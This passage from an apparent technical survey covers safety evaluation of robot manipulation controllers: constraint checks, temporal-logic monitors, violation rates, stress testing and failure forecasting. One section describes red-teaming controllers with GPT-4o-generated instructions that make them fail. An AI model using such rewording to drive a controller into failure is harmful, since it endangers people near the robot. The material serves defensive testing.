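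Some of these violations may come from the tasks. When the instruction was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every controller broke a constraint. Either the task requires the contact that broke the constraint, in which case the check should not apply, or all nine controllers learned the same unsafe behavior. We can't tell which from the recordings alone.

The labels can also be used for training. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 1,600 times on one group of LIBERO tasks. Of the 1,577 runs that succeeded, 202 were unsafe. From the successful runs they formed 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position, which success labels alone could not distinguish. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one example over another, to make the controller favor the safe run in each pair.

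The safety rate rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three repetitions of the training, with individual results between 88.5% and 94.5%. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Imitating a random selection of the safe successes gave a safety rate of 86.0%. The test runs used new starting positions but the same ten tasks and checks. Almost all the violations in the training data were objects pushed more than 5 mm, so the experiment gives little evidence about spills or hard impacts.

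### Checking the order of events

Some constraints concern the order of events rather than a measured limit. For example, a robot may touch raw chicken and may touch a clean plate, but it shouldn't touch the plate right after the chicken. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) can express such rules. A trace lists which statements, such as "the gripper holds the mug", are true at each step. LTLf has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", as well as "next", which refers to the following step.

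Because the trace is finite, "eventually" means before the recording ends, which supplies the deadline that an ordinary liveness property lacks.

During a run, the verdict may still change. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026), a requirement is always in one of four states, depending on how the run could continue:

| State | Example |
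|---|---|
| Currently satisfied | "The arm never touches the hand", before any contact |
| Permanently violated | The same rule, after a contact |
| Currently violated | "The mug eventually reaches the shelf", while the arm is carrying it |
| Permanently satisfied | The same rule, once the mug has been on the shelf |

A program can track these states with a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The program never has to reread the run, because the automaton's current state records everything relevant so far. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes how to translate a formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy it. Earlier monitors often treated runs as infinite sequences and needed automata designed for them. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) applies the finite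 version to business processes, which also have to follow rules about order.

### Templates and resets in SafeManip

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) used LTLf to check robot runs in the same two simulators. Its ten rule templates fall into eight categories, including stable grasps, contamination and reaching into cupboards. The templates refer to properties such as "fragile" or "raw" instead of named objects, so one rule can cover every raw food in the kitchen. The paper's catalogue assigns 60 such properties to 262 kinds of objects and fixtures.

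One template requires that once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until the robot releases it. Its automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "holding" when the gripper closes around an object. If the robot releases the object before it starts to slip, the automaton returns to "waiting". If the object starts to slip first, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

This is logically correct, since no later event can undo the violation, but it stops the automaton from recording any further violations in the run. If the robot nearly dropped the mug three times, the automaton would record only one violation. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition, such as the robot regaining a stable grasp or no longer holding the object. The program records the violation, waits for recovery and then resets the automaton to "waiting". It can then count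 repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

A program that applies the templates literally will misjudge some runs. If a run ends while the robot is still correctly holding the mug, the program would report a violation because the release never happened. If the mug slipped out of the gripper, the program might count the lost contact as a release and the grasp as safe. Huang and colleagues fix the first problem by accepting a grasp that stays stable until the recording ends. For the second, they add a rule that every grasp must end deliberately, with the gripper opening or the object already resting on something. They also set a five-second deadline for "eventually" in rules such as "a released object comes to rest". After these changes, the ten templates became 20 working checks.

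Huang and colleagues' program ignores any forbidden contact that lasts up to 20 recorded steps, or one second, and has no force limit. In SafeVLA-Bench, the typical LIBERO contact above 200 N lasted a single step, or 50 milliseconds. A short, hard blow to a cupboard would therefore violate only Fan and colleagues' constraint, while an arm leaning gently on it for two seconds would violate only Huang and colleagues'. Both studies call what they count contact violations, but they count different events, so their rates are not comparable.

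### Counting violations per opportunity

Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of triggering events, which are the events that bring a rule into force, because a robot that rarely picks things up has few chances to drop them. If one robot loses its grip 20 times in 1,000 grasps and another loses its grip five times in 100, the second has fewer violations but a higher rate per grasp, 5% against 2%.

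Huang and colleagues tested seven controllers, with 50 runs for each task. The risk of a violation per triggering event, which accounts for the number of opportunities, was about 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed runs than in successful ones, depending on the controller. Every controller also had violations in its successful runs, at a rate of 0.007 to 0.041 per event, and a failure predictor would miss these.

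On LIBERO, the controllers that succeeded more often also had fewer violations per event. In the kitchen they had more, but with only five controllers, that could easily be due to chance. Three versions of one controller, GR00T N1.5, each trained on different data, give a more controlled comparison. Success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7% across the versions, while violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. As success rose, grasps became more stable, but the robot more often failed to get objects or liquids into the right container.

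The violation rate rose from about 0.03 per event in the simplest kitchen tasks to about 0.075 in the longest, and the share of runs with any violation rose from 12% to 60%. An operator needs to know the share of runs as well as the rate, because small risks add up over a run. If each event carries a 2% risk and the events are independent, a run with 20 events has a 33% chance of at least one violation.

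Huang and colleagues also gave a controller a long prompt that listed the hazards and told it to be careful. Violations fell only from 71.8% to 65.1% of runs, while success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. This was an exploratory test of one controller, but the result fits the earlier evidence that such models often follow instructions poorly.

The rate per event can also be misleading. For contamination it was above 1, because a single contact with raw food can lead to several violations. Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the tasks rather than the controllers, because the benchmark's designers had placed raw food in contact with boards and plates.

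### Safety scores for household chores

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the top two controllers from a competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores. The benchmark's usual score is the share of sub-goals the robot has met when the run ends, regardless of what happened during the run.

Their first alternative to the usual score gives credit for a sub-goal only if the robot also handled the object safely and left it upright where that matters. In one chore, the robot must put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the door open. The usual score is 3/4, and the safety score is 2/4.

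Another version adds a sub-goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, which must not fall or move more than 10 cm. In a lunch-packing run, the robot met four of the six original sub-goals and kept the lunch box in place but dropped the board. It scored (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.625, compared with 4/6, or 0.67, under the usual method.

Violations don't always lower the safety score. Over 20 chores, the leading controller's safety score averaged 0.239, barely below its usual score of 0.256. Dropping an object often prevents the robot from meeting the sub-goal, and a sub-goal that scores zero has no credit to lose. When the other controller cooked bacon, it averaged 4.8 violations involving the objects it had to handle, but both its scores were 0.057.

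The version with supporting objects even rewards inactivity. In the cabbage-cooking chore, the leading controller met no sub-goals and averaged 1.7 violations, yet it scored 0.389 because it left some of the supporting objects undisturbed. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556. The number of violations, which Rasouli and colleagues also report, is more informative than either score. A more capable robot would probably commit more violations, since these two controllers often got stuck before they had much chance to do damage.

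Rasouli and colleagues object to counting every contact as a collision. A robot may have to touch a mattress to pick something up from a bed, or push one object aside to reach another, so they count harmful consequences instead. However, they only consider objects that are part of the task. If the robot were told to shelve a mug, they would not count damage to a laptop beside it.

### Automatic checks and human judgment

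Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCasa*, had people label runs from video. They ran GR00T N1.5 600 times on six pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa-365, and two annotators looked for drops and collisions from four camera views. After removing 80 runs that were ambiguous or did not fit their categories, they had 520:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 358 | 41 |
| Failure | 79 | 42 |

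About 10% of the successes and 35% of the failures were unsafe. Overall, 16% of the 520 runs were unsafe. With the 80 removed runs included, the rate would be between 14% if all of them were safe and 27% if all were unsafe. Each annotator labeled different tasks, so the data don't show how often two people would agree about the same run.

In SafeVLA-Bench, 56% of the same model's successful kitchen runs broke a constraint. That study covered more tasks and also used different checks. On video, a force of 201 N against a cupboard may look like ordinary contact, and a can tilted by 20° looks harmless. The annotators may have missed real hazards, and the program may have counted trivial ones. In a preliminary comparison, Kim and colleagues found that simulator-based checks and human labels disagreed substantially. For example, some collisions were obvious on video but not in the robot's recorded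 motion.

The results were better for SafeManip, where Huang and colleagues checked their program on recordings of people steering the robots. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations the program had found and 19 cases it had marked as safe. This is good evidence that the program raises few false alarms, at least on human demonstrations. The evidence that it misses few violations is much weaker, because even if the 19 cases were a random sample, about one in seven of its "safe" verdicts could still be wrong.

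A model that takes in images and text could label runs without access to a simulator's internal data. Kim and colleagues tested six such models on 249 of the labeled runs, 83 of them unsafe, then retested two of the six after training them on other labeled recordings. The best model, one of the two trained this way, was 74.7% accurate, compared with 66.7% for calling every run safe. Based on its published scores, it caught 42 of the 83 unsafe runs and raised 22 false alarms. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose video frames from each unsafe run around the moment the violation began, which an evaluator with unlabeled recordings would not know.

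### How checks go wrong

**Limits are stand-ins for harm.** The 200 N limit comes from a specification about contact with human bodies, and it is a poor guide to how much force a laptop can withstand. When Fan and colleagues halved their force limits, the average safety rate in the kitchen fell from 49.1% to 26.3%. When they raised the limits to 500 N, it rose to 76.8%. The robots' motions were identical in all three cases. The controllers' rankings changed less, but at 500 N the controller with the highest safety rate changed in all five groups of tasks.

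A check can also measure the wrong thing. The slip check in SafeVLA-Bench found no violations in any LIBERO run. It seems to compare an object's height with its height before the robot lifted it, so an object that slid 10 cm through the fingers in mid-air would pass. SafeManip compares the object's position in the gripper with its position one step earlier and allows a shift of up to 3 cm. A mug sliding at 10 cm per second would also pass, because it would move less than 3 cm in each step, although a separate rule should record a violation once the mug fell out of the gripper.

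**Some phases go unchecked.** One LIBERO task is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Closing the door moves part of the microwave, so a tag switches off the check on moved objects for the entire run. If the robot knocks something over while still carrying the mug, the program doesn't record it. Six of SafeManip's 20 checks never apply to LIBERO because LIBERO's scenes contain no raw food, taps or push buttons. A perfect record on those checks would not be evidence of safety, so the rate per triggering event rightly leaves them out.

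**Simulated forces are imprecise.** MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind both benchmarks, calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short peaks in force and makes their size depend partly on the software. Most of LIBERO's force violations are such peaks. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two recorded steps, 64% of those violations disappeared. Even by this stricter count, the fifteen LIBERO controllers with the highest success rates broke a constraint in 10% to 22% of their runs.

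Physical robots avoid this problem but record less data. Fan and colleagues ran a small controller 40 times on an inexpensive arm. The arm had no force sensors, so they could judge only slips and moved objects, and only from video. Four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe because the object slipped or fell early, though it still landed in the box. Checking for moved objects automatically would require extra equipment to track everything on the table.

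**The LIBERO and RoboCasa scenes contain no people**, so none of the results cover the most serious hazard in the mug task. The missing check, "the distance between the arm and the hand always stays above the limit," is easy to write as a short STL formula, but running it requires a recording that includes the hand's position and a limit that someone can justify. Fan and colleagues added a ninth check, for twisting forces, and their program applied it to 600 stored runs in 1.3 seconds. They left this check out of their safety rates because they could find no defensible limit.

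## Searching for failures before deployment

Programs that check recordings can find violations only in recorded runs, so an engineer has to choose the conditions in which to test a controller. The simplest method is to draw them at random from the conditions the robot will meet at work, which quickly reveals common violations. If a controller breaks a constraint in 20% of its runs, as many did in SafeVLA-Bench, ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one violation. Violations such as hitting somebody's hand should be very rare, if they happen at all, and rare violations are much harder to find this way.

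### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the arm shelves the mug 300 times without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/300 = 1%, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

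By the rule of three, a controller that completes n test runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1 in 100, so an arm that shelves 200 mugs a day could still cause two violations a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or about three weeks of nonstop testing at one run a minute. The limit applies only to the test conditions, so it no longer holds once somebody raises the shelf.

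### Adaptive stress testing

A program can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next test conditions, instead of drawing them at random. A black-box search does this without examining the controller's internals, which suits large neural networks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure (which it calls falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

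The search needs a number that shows how close a run came to failing, such as its robustness with respect to a Signal Temporal Logic requirement. If a robot arm must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand, runs with minimum distances of 12 cm and 40 cm both pass, but the 12 cm run is a better starting point for finding a violation.

Adaptive stress testing, which dates from 2015, looks for the most likely failure. Likelihood matters because a simulated person can almost always cause a collision by thrusting a hand in front of a robot arm at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from that. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

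The method trains a second program, by reinforcement learning, to choose disturbances such as another aircraft's turns. This program receives three kinds of reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is lower for unlikely disturbances
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences get higher totals. In the mug task, a single lunge by the person, with a probability of 0.001, would score −6.9. Three slightly unusual hand movements, each with a probability of 0.2, would score −4.8 in total. If both lead to a collision and everything else is equal, the search ranks the three hand movements higher.

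Lee and colleagues could not see the internal state of the ACAS X software, so their search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It built a tree of seed sequences, extended the branches with the highest rewards, and occasionally tried less-explored ones. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters, whereas random simulation found none in the same computing time. In the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed it.

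In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions. In some of these, all three pilots were advised to follow the same climb rate, so obeying the advice did not separate them. The developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the search can find real design faults as well as rare chance events.

A variant compares two systems by rewarding failures that occur in one but not the other. Across 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older system failed. An engineer could use the same approach to check whether retraining a robot controller has introduced new violations.

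### Predicting failures from a few physical trials

A simulator may leave out whatever causes the real robot to fail. Predictive red teaming and video-model evaluation are meant to forecast failures without running the robot, but a few well-chosen physical trials can be used to correct a simulator directly. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an arm that used a diffusion policy to push a T-shaped block onto a target, varying only the block's starting position.

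Their method relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value at an untested point from the values at nearby tested points. If the risk is 0.1 at one starting position and 0.2 at another close by, the model will predict something in between for a position halfway between them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Simulate the controller from 900 evenly spaced starting positions, with different amounts of noise, and record where it fails.
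2. Run ten physical trials from positions where the simulator predicts no failure and the block travels widely. Fit the Gaussian process to these results and the simulated failures.
3. Run ten more trials one at a time. Start each where the current model predicts no failure, as far as possible from earlier trials, and refit the model afterwards.

The last step is a deliberate search for mistakes in the model's predictions of success. On 20 new physical runs, a model fitted only to simulations predicted one of the nine failures (11%), while the model that included physical trials predicted eight (89%). The number of successes predicted correctly fell from ten to nine out of 11. Most of the difference came from limits on the arm's reach, which the simulator ignored. With only nine failures, the true detection rate of the model with physical trials could be anywhere from about half to nearly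 100%.

In a second experiment, 30 physical trials with a small racing car raised the share of failures predicted from 36% to 100%. The car used a conventional controller, and its wheels slipped at speeds that were manageable in the simulator.

Both experiments scored task performance rather than harm. The arm's risk score was 1 minus the block's greatest overlap with the target, and the car's score combined its path-following errors with its final distance from the goal. An engineer could instead score how close the arm came to a padded dummy hand. The search was also easier because each experiment varied only two inputs. Twenty trials would cover a much smaller share of the possible conditions if lighting, weight, friction and camera position varied too.

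Later work has continued to use active learning, which means choosing each trial based on earlier results. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) combines learning about a system with optimizing it, and cites a 2025 paper by Parashar, Zhang, Li and Fan that takes the cost of each trial into account. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies active testing to general-purpose robot controllers.

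### Learning to search scene changes

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) searches over changes to the scene, such as a black table or green lighting, using very few robot runs. It first records runs under various changes and labels each a success or a failure. A neural network then converts each run's image and a short text description into 512 numbers that act as coordinates. Training moves runs with the same outcome closer together and runs with different outcomes farther apart.

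A reinforcement learning program then searches this space for failures. At each step it picks a point, which is assigned the outcome of the nearest labeled run. The reward for a failure is K/(d + 1) − 5n, where K is a constant, d is a penalty that grows with the distance from known runs, and n is the number of consecutive repeats of the same choice. If K is 100 and there are no repeats, the reward is 100 for a failure at a known point and 50 when d is 1; three repeats reduce it by 15. Successes receive a negative reward.

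After training, the program can rank conditions by how likely they are to cause failure. Sagar and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of conditions, each with one that led to success and one that led to failure. It ranked the failing condition higher in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4o, given five examples, averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. On 21 changes that had not appeared in training, the program's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, so an engineer should confirm a predicted failure by running the robot.

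Retraining a cube-lifting controller on the highest-ranked failures raised its score from 67.9% to 92.8% using 1.3 GB of data, compared with 85.5% after retraining on all known failures, which used 9 GB.

RoboMD treats a missed grasp and a blow to someone's hand as the same outcome. Its "Failure Severity Index" gives the greatest weight to the most probable failure rather than the most damaging one, so it does not separate them either. If a black table caused missed grasps in 80% of runs and green lighting caused collisions in 10%, the index would rate the missed grasps as more severe.

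### Sampling near the edge of success

ROBOGATE, which Kim published in March 2026, concentrates its tests on conditions where a controller succeeds about half the time, because conditions where it always succeeds or always fails reveal little about where it starts to fail. The search varies eight parameters of a simulated pick-and-place task: friction; the object's mass, center of mass, size, shape and placement; errors in the arm's joint positions; and the number of obstacles.

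In the first stage, Kim ran a scripted controller 10,000 times on a Franka Panda arm, using Latin hypercube sampling for the continuous parameters. This method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once, so the tests cover the whole range evenly. The program then found the ranges in which between 30% and 70% of runs succeeded and sampled parameters from them for another 10,000 runs.

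Kim fitted a formula to all 20,000 runs. It gives the friction coefficient needed for a 50% success rate as (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m), where m is the object's mass in kilograms. A 0.1 kg object needs a coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object about 0.82. The paper gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, which does not match its formula.

The evidence that sampling near the boundary helps is weak. Kim measured how often a fitted model gave a failed run a higher predicted risk than a successful one. This rate rose from 75.4% with the first 10,000 runs to 78.0% with all 20,000. Doubling the data could account for some or all of that gain, and Kim did not test whether 10,000 more runs spread over the full range would have produced the same improvement.

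ROBOGATE classifies failures by type after each run. For the Franka arm, 38.1% of failures were timeouts, 26.6% were lost grips, 20.4% were collisions and 14.9% were missed grasps. Kim counts collisions as safety violations and timeouts only as lost performance. Any contact between the arm and something other than the target object counts as a collision, whether the arm brushes the table or hits it hard.

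Searching only near the boundary of success can miss conditions in which a failure is especially likely to be a collision. By these labels, timeouts were the most common failure at low friction, but collisions became the most common above a friction coefficient of about 0.77. In the combined data, more than 70% of runs succeeded when friction was above 0.8, so a search that used those figures to look only for success rates of 30% to 70% would skip that range.

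Kim also tested seven VLA models on 68 fixed scenarios. None succeeded even once, including a version of GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on one group of LIBERO tasks. The number of runs with collisions varied widely:

| Model | Successes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, retrained on LIBERO | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6, original | 0 | 8 |
| Octo-Small | 0 | 8 |
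| Octo-Base | 0 | 13 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 66 |

Anyone looking only at success would rate these models as equally bad. By the rule of three, a model with no collisions in 68 runs could still have a collision rate of about 4%, if the scenarios were a random sample. The boundary search would find nothing in these models, because none of them succeeded in 30% to 70% of runs anywhere.

### Rewording ordinary instructions

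The wording of a person's instructions is another condition that can change. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write instructions that describe a task the robot can do but might still make it fail. GPT-4o received an image of the scene and a short task name, and wrote five sets of instructions. The program kept the set with the most varied wording, ran the robot on it, and added the instructions that caused failures to the next prompt as examples.

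On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a controller called 3D Diffuser Actor succeeded in 90% of runs with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can fell from 76% to 30.8% with instructions generated in a single round, without feedback from failures. That drop is close to the one OpenVLA showed with reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus.

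Some everyday phrases caused failures. The instruction "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" never worked for opening a drawer, although "yourself" is arguably ambiguous when said to a robot. Instructions that made 3D Diffuser Actor fail often made another controller, GR-1, fail too, so engineers may be able to reuse them to test other controllers.

The search rewarded only task failure. In a separate test, Karnik and colleagues looked for objects falling off the table and found examples even when the instructions were harmless, such as to rotate a block and keep it in place. They report individual cases but no rate, so it is unclear whether the wording made these accidents more likely.

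### How the objective shapes the results

A search concentrates on whatever earns the most reward. Suppose the arm misses the mug in 95% of runs in dim light, and hits the person's hand in 5% of runs in which they reach across the table. A search that rewards any failure will concentrate on runs in dim light and return hundreds of missed grasps. It will also ignore unsafe successes, in which the arm hits the hand but still gets the mug to the shelf. A search that rewards broken constraints would return the runs in which the arm hits the hand, whether or not the mug reached the shelf.

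| Method | What its search looks for | Does the search target harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing on ACAS X | Two aircraft too close together | Yes |
| Parashar and colleagues | Poor overlap or poor path following | No |
| RoboMD | Any task failure | No |
| ROBOGATE | Success rates from 30% to 70% | No, but it labels collisions afterwards |
| Embodied red teaming | Any task failure | No |

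Most of these methods could look for harm if given a different objective, such as a severity score or the margin by which a run breaks a constraint. The main obstacle is the test scene, because a search can't find a blow to a person's hand in a simulator without people. RoboMD would also need labeled examples of violations to learn from.

Even a safety objective can fail to separate mild failures from severe ones. Once adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it optimizes only for likelihood, not severity. If any contact with the hand counts as a failure, the search may converge on a light brush of the sleeve and miss the rarer run in which the arm traps someone's fingers. An engineer can run separate searches with different force limits to find both.

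### Turning found failures into a failure rate

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18% of the encounters they searched, but this figure does not estimate how often near-collisions would occur. For a later ACAS X prototype, the estimated probability of a near-collision was about 0.017% across nearly six million encounters from the same statistical model, roughly a thousand times lower. A search tries many disturbances in each encounter and favors those that lead to failure, so the number of failures it finds depends on how extensive the search is.

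Importance sampling can estimate the rate of safety violations in real use from tests that deliberately favor dangerous conditions. The engineer chooses test conditions with known probabilities, then weights each run by p/q, where p is the probability of its conditions in real use and q is their probability in the test. The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the runs with violations, divided by the total number of runs.

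Suppose a search has shown that the arm is most dangerous when the person's hand is near its path, which happens in 1% of real runs. The engineer puts a dummy hand near the path in half of 1,000 test runs:

| | Hand near the path | Hand elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real runs, p | 1% | 99% |
| Share of test runs, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Test runs | 500 | 500 |
| Violations | 50 | 0 |

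The unweighted rate would be 50/1,000, or 5%. The weighted rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. In 1,000 randomly chosen runs, the engineer would expect about one violation and could easily see none. If violations never happen with the hand elsewhere, random testing would need more than 50,000 runs to give an equally precise estimate.

That condition matters because, by the rule of three, 500 clean runs with the hand elsewhere are still consistent with a violation rate there of up to about 0.6%, which is larger than the whole estimate. A single violation in those runs would have a weight of 1.98 and nearly triple the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works best when the search has found all the common ways to cause harm, and the engineer should still spend part of the budget on conditions that seem safe.

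The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in real use, but nobody knows it in advance. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to approximate it. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, shifts the test distribution towards them and repeats. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common stages. If the arm comes within 10 cm of the hand in 10% of runs, within 5 cm in 10% of those, and touches it in 10% of those, the probability of contact is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

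Versions of a learned controller saved earlier in training fail more often and in related ways, so engineers can use those failures to learn which conditions to test in the final version. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that the same tests can estimate the probability of failure and collect examples of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adapts the choice of disturbances to the system's state during a run.

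All these estimates depend on p, which has to be measured by observing the workplace. If people's hands are near the arm's path in 5% of real runs instead of 1%, the same 50 violations imply a violation rate of 0.5%.

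## Forecasting failure under new conditions without running the robot

Most of these searches require running the controller in the new conditions, either on a physical robot or in a simulator built for the task. An engineer who plans to raise the shelf, or to let visitors stand beside the table, would like to forecast failures before making the change. Two methods from Google DeepMind do this using photographs of familiar scenes. RoboART, from February 2025, edits the photographs and measures how unfamiliar the results are to the controller. The other, from December 2025, runs the controller inside a video that a generative model produces in response to the controller's commands.

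### Scoring edited photographs

As Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Predictive Red Teaming*, RoboART needs the controller, its success rate in familiar conditions, and photographs from the start of familiar runs. For each change in conditions, it works as follows:

1. An image generator edits about 100 photographs to show the change, such as a person standing near the table. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best one or discards all four.
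2. The controller processes each edited image, and a program records its embedding, the list of numbers into which the network converts the image before computing a motion.
3. The program measures the distance between this embedding and those of the most similar training images. It flags the image if the average distance exceeds a threshold.
4. The forecast success rate is 1 minus the share of images flagged.

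The threshold depends on the known success rate. If the controller succeeds in 65% of familiar runs, the program uses conformal prediction to choose a threshold that about 35% of familiar images exceed. With 99 held-out photographs, the threshold is the 65th smallest distance. If 90 of 100 edited images exceed it, the forecast success rate is 10%.

The method assumes only that the share of unfamiliar images rises in step with the share of failures, so the 35% of familiar images above the threshold need not come from the runs that fail. Using the controller's own embedding makes this assumption more plausible. A general novelty detector might flag every photograph with a new tablecloth and forecast 0% success, even if tablecloths don't affect the robot's behavior. In the controller's embedding, those photographs may stay close to the training images.

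### Testing the forecasts on a robot arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested two diffusion policies that grasp objects on a pink mat. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 runs under familiar conditions. The researchers used RoboART to forecast the policies' success under twelve changes: three colors of light, three colors of mat, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They then ran each policy at least 20 times under every change, for more than 500 trials in total.

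The rank correlation between forecast and measured success was 0.8 for one controller and 0.7 for the other (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). The forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first and 19 for the second. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would put the measured rate off by about 9 points on average, so the first controller's forecast error is about as low as this test could show. Majumdar and colleagues describe the second controller's error as roughly within the noise too, but this seems too favorable because 19 points is about twice the error expected from chance.

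Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the controller's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while having a person stand nearby barely changed it. This is surprising because the demonstrations had varied the objects' positions on the table, which might have prepared the controller better for a small height change than for a person nearby. RoboART correctly forecast that the height change would do more damage. However, the edit for this test recolored the mat as well as zooming in on the table, so part of the forecast drop may have come from the color.

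Forecasts can also guide training. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for the first controller: blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. After further training, its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in these conditions and two- to fivefold under other colors of light and mat. The researchers didn't train a comparison controller on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the forecasts.

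An engineer using RoboART on a new controller should expect somewhat worse accuracy than the researchers reported. They used different settings for their two controllers, including the number of training images to compare with, and an engineer without hardware results would not know which settings to choose. Across the settings they tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the first controller and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the second. The success rate under familiar conditions is also uncertain, and an error in it shifts every forecast. A controller that succeeds in 65% of 30 runs could have a true rate from about 45% to 80%.

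More realistic images might not help much. When Majumdar and colleagues ran the same detector on real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. They had only about 20 real photographs per change and 100 edited ones, so the comparison is noisy. Still, it suggests the main weakness may be the assumed link between novelty and failure.

### Running the controller inside a generated video

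A video world model can simulate a whole run instead of judging it by its first image. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using two specially trained versions of Google's video generator Veo 2:

1. An image editor changes a photograph from the robot's overhead camera, for example by adding a pink brush to a scene that contains a banana. If necessary, the engineer changes the instruction too, here to name the brush instead of the banana.
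2. One version of Veo 2 generates matching views for the robot's other three cameras.
3. The controller receives the four images and the instruction, and outputs one second of motion.
4. The other version of Veo 2 generates the next images from the current ones and the planned robot poses.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the video is eight seconds long. A person then labels the run a success or a failure.

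The team compared these forecasts with more than 1,600 trials on two-armed robots, covering eight versions of a VLA model and five tasks. The forecasts ranked the eight versions accurately in familiar scenes. The team then edited scenes to include a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up, tested five versions on them, and recreated the edited scenes physically.

They measured the accuracy of the rankings with a rank-violation score, formally called the mean maximum rank violation. For each condition, a program finds all the others that the forecast ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It takes the largest difference in real success rates among those pairs, or 0 if there are none, and averages the results over all conditions. The same formula can rank controllers instead of conditions. Suppose the results for one controller were:

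| Change | Real success | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|
| Soft toy | 70% | 40% |
| Colored cloth | 60% | 45% |
| New object | 30% | 10% |

The forecast reverses the order of the toy and the cloth, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. Each therefore contributes 0.10 and the new object contributes 0, which average to a score of about 0.07. A score of 0 means the order is right, but the rates can still be wrong. Forecasts of 35%, 30% and 15% would have a rank-violation score of 0 and a correlation of 1, even though each is half the real rate.

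For the controller that did best in familiar scenes, the rank-violation score across the four kinds of change was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. The forecasts correctly ranked a new object as the most damaging change, followed by the cloth and then the soft toys. With only four points, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The forecast success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. An engineer could use them to choose between two controllers, but not to check whether one meets a target such as 95% success.

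The videos can also show why a controller fails. When the instruction named the pink brush, the simulated arm often went for the more familiar banana, like the controllers in LIBERO-Plus that reached for the wrong food.

### Unsafe behavior in simulated scenes

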